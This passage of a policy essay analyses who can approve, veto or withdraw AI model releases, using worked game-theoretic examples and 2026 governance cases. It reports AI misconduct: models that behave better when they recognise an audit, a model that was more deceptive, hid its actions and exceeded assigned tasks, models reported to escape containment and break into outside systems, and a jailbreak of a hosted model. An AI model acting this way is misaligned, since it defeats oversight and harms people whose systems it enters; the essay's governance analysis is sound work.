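The disadvantage is that examining a complex algorithm may require the training data and a lot of expertise. Rules about outcomes become more attractive when inspection is demanding and when the training data closely resemble the conditions of use, because outcomes then depend less on luck. Gillis and colleagues build on work by Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess on "algorithmic explainers" for use at this middle stage.

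A regulator can also save money by setting a standard for the middle stage but checking compliance only after harm occurs. In the release example, suppose the standard is a signal of at least 2/3 and the developer has a bias of 1. If the developer submits only models that meet the standard, a regulator that inspects every submission will inspect a third of all models. A regulator that inspects only after harm will inspect one in 18. The developer will still comply if it faces a fine of 2 for releasing a model with a weaker signal. At a signal just below 2/3, the developer expects to gain 2/3 from release, and a one-in-three chance of the fine cancels that gain.

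Inspection after release is therefore worth 0.167 to the principal, minus the cost of a few inspections. A fine of 2 for every unsafe release would also produce the right cutoff without any inspection, but developers that had met the standard and were unlucky would have to pay it too. Inspection after release makes sense when the developer can pay the fine, keeps honest records and cannot cause harm too large to tolerate even once. If any of these conditions fails, the regulator needs to inspect before release.

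deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, asks which party should control each part of an AI audit. The company that deploys a system declares the situations in which it will work, an independent party draws the audit sample, and the regulator limits how often a certificate may be wrong. App stores, cloud platforms or insurers then check the certificate. All five of the paper's studies are synthetic, so they show how the rules behave in simulations and not how any real AI system behaves. In one, a system fails 6 per cent of the time against a limit of 5 per cent, but cuts its failures by 60 per cent whenever it recognises an audit. If it recognises every audit, it passes wrongly 74 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent when the auditor secretly samples ordinary use. Another study concerns withdrawal. It replaces a deteriorating system with a costly fallback, which cuts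 failures from about 220 to 41 but can still raise the total loss once the cost of the fallback counts. A regulator that looks only at incidents will therefore withdraw systems too readily.

### When nobody can withdraw the release

Most arguments for acting after release depend on someone being able to withdraw the model. A company that offers a model through its own servers can switch it off. But once the company has published the weights, anyone who has copied them can keep running the model, and neither the company nor a regulator can recall the copies. The same problem arises if someone steals the weights of a hosted model.

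In the release example, screening before release is then worth 0.167 again instead of 0.083. Liability also weakens, because the company with assets of 1 can again pay for only half the harm. A regulator can still inspect the company's records afterwards and fine it, which may make the company more careful next time but does not reduce the harm from the published model.

If a release is irreversible, the two-stage rule loses its second stage. Guerreiro and colleagues treat this as the special case in which the second period has no weight. The regulator should then allow a release if the expected benefits are at least as large as the expected harm, and forbid it otherwise. In the simplified case, where the regulator expects a net loss of 1 per user, the algorithm would never reach anyone. The 2023 version adds that, with shared beliefs, full liability still works for irreversible releases,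 and so does a limit on how novel an algorithm may be.

This special case may be too pessimistic about AI, because a model can first be released in a form that is reversible. Suppose hosted access is worth 1 if the model is safe and −0.5 if it is unsafe, since the regulator withdraws an unsafe model after a quarter of the harm. Publishing the weights is worth 1.2 if the model is safe and −2 if it isn't. If the only options were publishing and withholding, the regulator would publish only if the probability that the model is safe were at least 0.625. If it had to choose once and for all between hosting and publishing, it would publish only if that probability were above 0.88.

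The principal can also host the model first and publish it after seeing the evidence. If a quarter of the benefit comes from the hosted period, this option is worth 0.25 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 1.15 when the model is safe and −0.5 when it is not. Immediate publication then gains only 0.05 on a safe model and loses an extra 1.5 on an unsafe one, so it is worthwhile only if the probability that the model is safe is above about 0.97. Hosted access makes sense above 0.30 in this example, so approval for it is very weak support for publication.

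The calculation assumes that running a model as a hosted service reveals the dangers of publishing its weights. It may not, because people who have the weights can remove safeguards and retrain the model in ways that a hosted service prevents. A regulator would need tests that imitate these changes before it could treat a period of hosted use without incidents as evidence that publication is safe.

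Henry and Ottaviani's results still hold when release is irreversible, because their model assumes irreversible approval. So do the earlier results about a single veto decision. But irreversibility makes repeated requests more dangerous, because a developer can apply again after each refusal and a single approval is permanent. If a regulator has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving publication each time, and its errors are independent, five requests give a 41 per cent chance of at least one wrong approval. Requiring substantial new evidence with each new request would reduce that risk.

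## Who can block an AI release in 2026

As of early December 2026, no US law generally required developers to get government approval before releasing an AI model. But in June the US government forced Anthropic to switch off two models that were already on sale, and OpenAI restricted the launch of another model at the government's request. Five questions help compare such cases with the theory: who decides on the release, whether an outside party can stop it beforehand or only afterwards, what happens if nobody acts, what the outside party can observe, and how well the developer can predict that party's preferences.

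### Developers that decide for themselves

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks list dangerous capabilities, the tests for them, and the safeguards a model needs before release. This resembles delegation within limits, except that the developer sets the limits. It also runs most of the tests, judges the results, and can rewrite the framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones.

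OpenAI used this discretion in September when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without checking back. According to *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* in The Free Press Journal, it also did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify. Outsiders therefore know that the model fell below OpenAI's standard but don't know how high that standard is.

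A developer's decision to withhold one model is also weak evidence that its preferences are close to the public's. In the release example, a developer so biased that the principal should ban release outright still withholds a quarter of its models voluntarily. The developer's choices in borderline cases would be more informative, but outsiders rarely see the evidence behind them.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has paused general releases until it is better at flagging misuse, and that Anthropic itself will judge when it is. Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts. It still believes that Anthropic delayed something, because the prospectus for the company's stock-market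 listing also discloses a delay. A false statement there carries legal risk, so in this case securities law gave outsiders more assurance than any AI law did.

### Vetoes inside companies

OpenAI has given a veto to its board's Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024 it authorised the committee to delay a launch until the company had addressed the committee's safety concerns. Agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 confirmed that the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release.

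The committee can veto a model before release, and it can learn much more about the model than most regulators can. But its members are OpenAI directors, so their preferences may be closer to the company's than to the public's. As the release example showed, even a veto holder that shares the developer's preferences is useful if it has a separate test. If the committee shares the company's preferences and also relies on its results, it will approve everything the company proposes.

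Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In June 2024 the New York Times reported a former OpenAI employee's claim that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied using the model, then confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version before the board reviewed them, and said the board approved them afterwards. In the formal models, a developer cannot release anything without the veto holder's consent. Inside a company, a veto works that way only if staff treat a limited test as a release and wait for a decision.

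### Access without a veto

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It asks developers to let government agencies examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The National Security Agency sets the classified threshold for which models qualify. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days and that the shorter period was a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* later reported that the resulting framework was complete.

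Participation is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch. The developer can release the model even if the agencies don't finish their tests in time or find something alarming. However, agencies can help a participating developer choose the "trusted partners" that receive a model early, and according to Mondaq, the order contains no criteria for selecting them. This gives officials some influence over partial releases.

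The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, also leaves the decision with the developer. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company commits to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. The committee must ensure that the company fixes any problems, but the published commitments don't mention a power to stop a release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord establishes no common auditor or single method of testing, so a company can choose who examines it and, to some extent, how.

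The accord has no legal force. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) lists the signatories as OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees a shift from the government scrutiny in the June order to what Trump called "self-policing". In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI. Its announced tasks do not include approving models.

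### What an embedded evaluator could add

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. Amodei's reason, quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), is that although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

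The pledge gives evaluators access but no power to block a release. The release example suggests how much that power matters. Suppose the evaluator has a test as good as the developer's and shares the result before the developer decides whether to release the model. The table shows the principal's expected value with no evaluator, with an evaluator who can only inform the developer, and with one who can also block the release.

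| Developer's bias | No evaluator | Evaluator with access only | Evaluator with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.181 | 0.206 |
| 5 | −0.094 | 0.122 | 0.191 |

A moderately biased developer also wants to avoid releasing an unsafe model, so better information is enough to change its decision. The veto becomes more valuable as the bias grows, but most of the improvement comes from the extra evidence. These figures assume that the evaluator designs its own test, reports honestly and shares the principal's preferences when it holds the veto. An evaluator that sees only the developer's own tests would add much less, and one that the developer can dismiss might hesitate to report bad results.

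### State laws and bills

Some US states have turned parts of this voluntary system into legal duties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced that ban with duties to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Neither version required prior approval. Under the original ban, developers would have judged the risk themselves and faced penalties afterwards.

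Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, but a developer does not need the auditor's consent to launch. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give developers with a certificate a defence against some lawsuits. Developers could still release uncertified models without that defence, so a certifier could not block a release. Another California bill, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to register with the state and meet rules on independence. This would address a gap in the White House accord, because an auditor has reason to please a company that selects and pays it.

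### Stopping a model that is already on sale

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate a model, demand access to it and require the developer to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer does not need the Commission's consent to release a model. The Commission's power also covers only the EU market, so a company could withdraw a model there and keep selling it elsewhere.

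The United States has no comparable statute for AI, but on 12 June its Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models launched days earlier. The letter required government permission before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable the models for all its customers to comply.

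The dispute concerned a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the government's concern, but that it had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, known software vulnerabilities. It said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the warning came from a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. Neither the government nor Anthropic explained which technical changes led the department to lift the restrictions on 30 June.

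AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 26 June it was restricting a new model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request. OpenAI at first offered the model only to partners the administration had approved. The June order gave officials no power to demand this, but the government had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, so a request was probably enough. In practice this is a veto before release, and it would not appear in a list of formal refusals.

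| Arrangement | Who decides | Outside power to stop a release | If nobody acts | What outsiders can see | Predictability of their preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Developer | None | Release | What the developer publishes | No outside party involved |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Company, subject to the committee | None; the veto is internal | Release | Outsiders see little; directors can ask for test results | Probably high for the company |
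| Embedded evaluators | Developer | None | Release | Much of what employees see | Less important without a veto |
| June executive order | Developer | None in law | Release after up to 30 days | The model itself | Low, since the threshold is secret |
| White House accord | Developer | None | Release | Depends on the chosen auditor | Depends on the auditor |
| New York and Illinois laws | Developer | No prior approval | Release | Frameworks, incident reports or audits | Fairly high, since duties are in writing |
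| EU AI Act | Developer, then the Commission | After release | Release | Documents and, on demand, the model | Moderate, since the powers are new |
| US export controls | Developer, then the Commerce Department | After release, as in June | Release | Tests and partners' reports | Low |

### The case for approval before release

In all these arrangements, a model is released unless somebody acts to stop it. Supporters of approval regulation want to reverse that default. *Certified Safe* bases its proposal on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A developer would need authorisation before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would specify the requirements for legal release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After checking the results, the regulator would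 issue a document stating the conditions of release.

Under the proposal, the regulator names its requirements before the final tests, so it cannot easily ask for more evidence each time the developer returns. Henry and Ottaviani's model helps to explain why this is an advantage. *Certified Safe* also gives practical reasons for the proposal: few companies can afford to train the most capable models, their development follows a fairly standard sequence, and a regulator with access from the start could also check that nobody can steal the weights.

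Amodei made a similar proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department's letter. He argued that political institutions were moving too slowly for AI. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and a government agency that could block or withdraw a model.

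Amodei kept to this position after the government had blocked his company's models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed five principles for legislation. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance. A law would address a problem in every voluntary scheme, where a careful developer that waits can lose customers to a rival that does not.

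*Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. The aviation comparison is less favourable if the count also includes the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft in Indonesia and Ethiopia, which killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration had certified the aircraft after leaving much of the detailed work to Boeing's employees. An approval process can therefore become delegation if the regulator lacks the staff or knowledge to do its own checks.

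### The case against it

Opponents of approval disagree about what is wrong with it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that the regulator would be a single point of failure. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. The concern is that whoever holds the veto may be obstructive or captured. Le Pogam also expects established companies to write the rules and keep out competitors. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would respond to Anthropic's proposals by accusing it of wanting to lock in its dominance.

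A rule that covers only the most capable models would fall mainly on companies that can already spend enormous sums on training. It could still help lock in incumbents, since large companies can spread the cost of compliance over more revenue. That danger is greater if the rule's threshold stays fixed while computation gets cheaper, because smaller companies would eventually cross it too.

A second group of critics worries about political favouritism. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, told The Register that a government role in choosing early customers could lead to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware notes that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a decision the company is challenging in court. Suspicions that the June letter was political are hard to dispel because the letter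 was private and stated no evidence, though the earlier label does not prove them.

OpenAI accepted the government's request in June but said this kind of oversight "should not become the long-term default". *Certified Safe* notes that Altman had supported approval regulation before the Senate in 2023. The two positions are compatible if he is objecting to informal vetting without published standards. NDTV Profit also reports criticism that the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up. The administration prefers cooperation. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

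*Certified Safe* also acknowledges that nobody has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee safety, or reliable experiments to show that a model meets each one. A threshold based on computation may also cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. These are serious objections to approving models using a fixed checklist, but they also apply to letting developers decide, because developers have to interpret the same unreliable tests.

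Other critics think approval would not go far enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts Amodei's premise that good management and moderate caution can reduce the risks to an acceptable level, and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. If these critics are right that a sufficiently powerful model is almost certain to be unsafe, the principal does not need expert judgment about each model, and a ban is better than either delegation or a veto.

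Congress has so far chosen none of these options. According to an article on Just Security, bills on the most capable AI models, including the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026, have repeatedly stalled in committee. The article also criticises an administration policy framework meant to discourage federal oversight while overriding state laws.

### How well the models fit

The calculations that favoured a veto assumed that an outside party had its own evidence, which is partly true in practice. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations helped to test Fable's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total. Amazon's later discovery shows that another tester can still find something new. But it also shows how hard evidence is to interpret, because Anthropic and the government apparently knew of the same jailbreak and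 disagreed about whether it was dangerous.

The National Security Agency's benchmark is classified, which keeps developers from training their models to pass it. But developers also can't learn much from a result that the agency doesn't explain. The agency could give them some of the benefit of publication by reporting the type and severity of a problem without revealing its questions.

The assumption that the status quo is safe is more doubtful. When one model is blocked, the public can still use older models and competitors' models. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its pause. It also cites Amodei's estimate that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a rival soon offers something equally dangerous,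 a veto over one company only delays the harm. The delay may still be useful if hospitals, banks and software companies use it to repair their systems. A national rule would cover all US developers, but it could not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights.

The US government also showed little commitment to a fixed rule when it used export controls. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after Anthropic pledged to deal with security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Unlike the veto holders in the formal models, the department could also bargain over the company's later conduct. This bargaining may have produced better safeguards, but it gives future developers a reason to hold back concessions for the next negotiation. A statute with published requirements would make such bargaining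 harder, though it would also slow the response to a new danger.

Developers cannot predict the government's preferences well either. Anthropic worked with the government on tests in the weeks before launch, but received the letter only days after the launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and to ensure alignment across the US government. His mention of alignment suggests that agencies may have wanted different things, so one agency's approval might not have bound the others. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the country still had no clear answer to who should stop a model, what evidence should trigger that decision and how the public would know whether it was justified.

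The June withdrawal was quick because customers could reach the models only through hosted services. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. and announced the same day that it was disabling both models. The restriction applied to foreign nationals, but it cut off American customers as well. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality, which could make a future cutoff narrower. Once a company has published a model's weights, even a recall order from the European Commission could only stop the company from distributing more copies.

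### Models used inside the company

A release veto also does not restrict how a company uses an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal reported that, since July, two OpenAI models had escaped containment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software, while another had accessed an Australian health database. OpenAI could refuse to release such a model and still use it to write software or conduct research. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that unreleased models could be misused internally or leak to adversaries. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, instead of waiting for a launch.

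The release example can be adapted to this case. Suppose an unsafe model still does total harm of 2, but 0.5 of it comes from use inside the company and happens whether or not the model goes on sale. Release then adds 1 if the model is safe and costs 1.5 if it is unsafe. Even a regulator that saw the developer's test results would approve release at a 60 per cent chance of safety instead of 67, because blocking it would no longer prevent all the harm. The public's expected value would be

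½·1·(1 − 0.6²) − ½·1.5·(1 − 0.6)² − ½·0.5 = −0.05.

The public would be better off if the company had never built the model. If the regulator could make the same decision before internal use began, the value would return to 0.167. The release veto becomes worthless once internal use causes a little under a fifth of the total harm. This calculation leaves out any public benefit from internal use, such as safety research, and assumes that the company can test the model safely before using it internally. Some incidents in 2026 happened during testing, so even a rule about internal use would have come too late to prevent them.

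*Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned use inside companies among the main challenges for approval regulation. It proposes starting the approval process before training, when the regulator can still refuse permission or require better security. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei's November proposals also cover more than release. They would require risk assessments before training and internal use, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build its successor. A qualified agency could extend the wait, which would give it a form of veto over at least this internal use.

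Anthropic has begun with a voluntary 14-day wait, during which a newly trained model that advances the company's capabilities may work on safety but not on making future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work. Even an honest manager could find the distinction hard to make, since a tool that finds errors in an AI model's reasoning may make the model both safer and more capable. An embedded evaluator with access to computing records could check what the model did during the wait, but could not stop a project that broke the rule without the company's cooperation or a legal power that does not yet exist.

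California's existing AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but not to wait for a reply. The Commerce Department's June letter went further in one respect by barring Anthropic's own foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American employees could continue, so the restriction depended on who the user was, not on what the model was doing.
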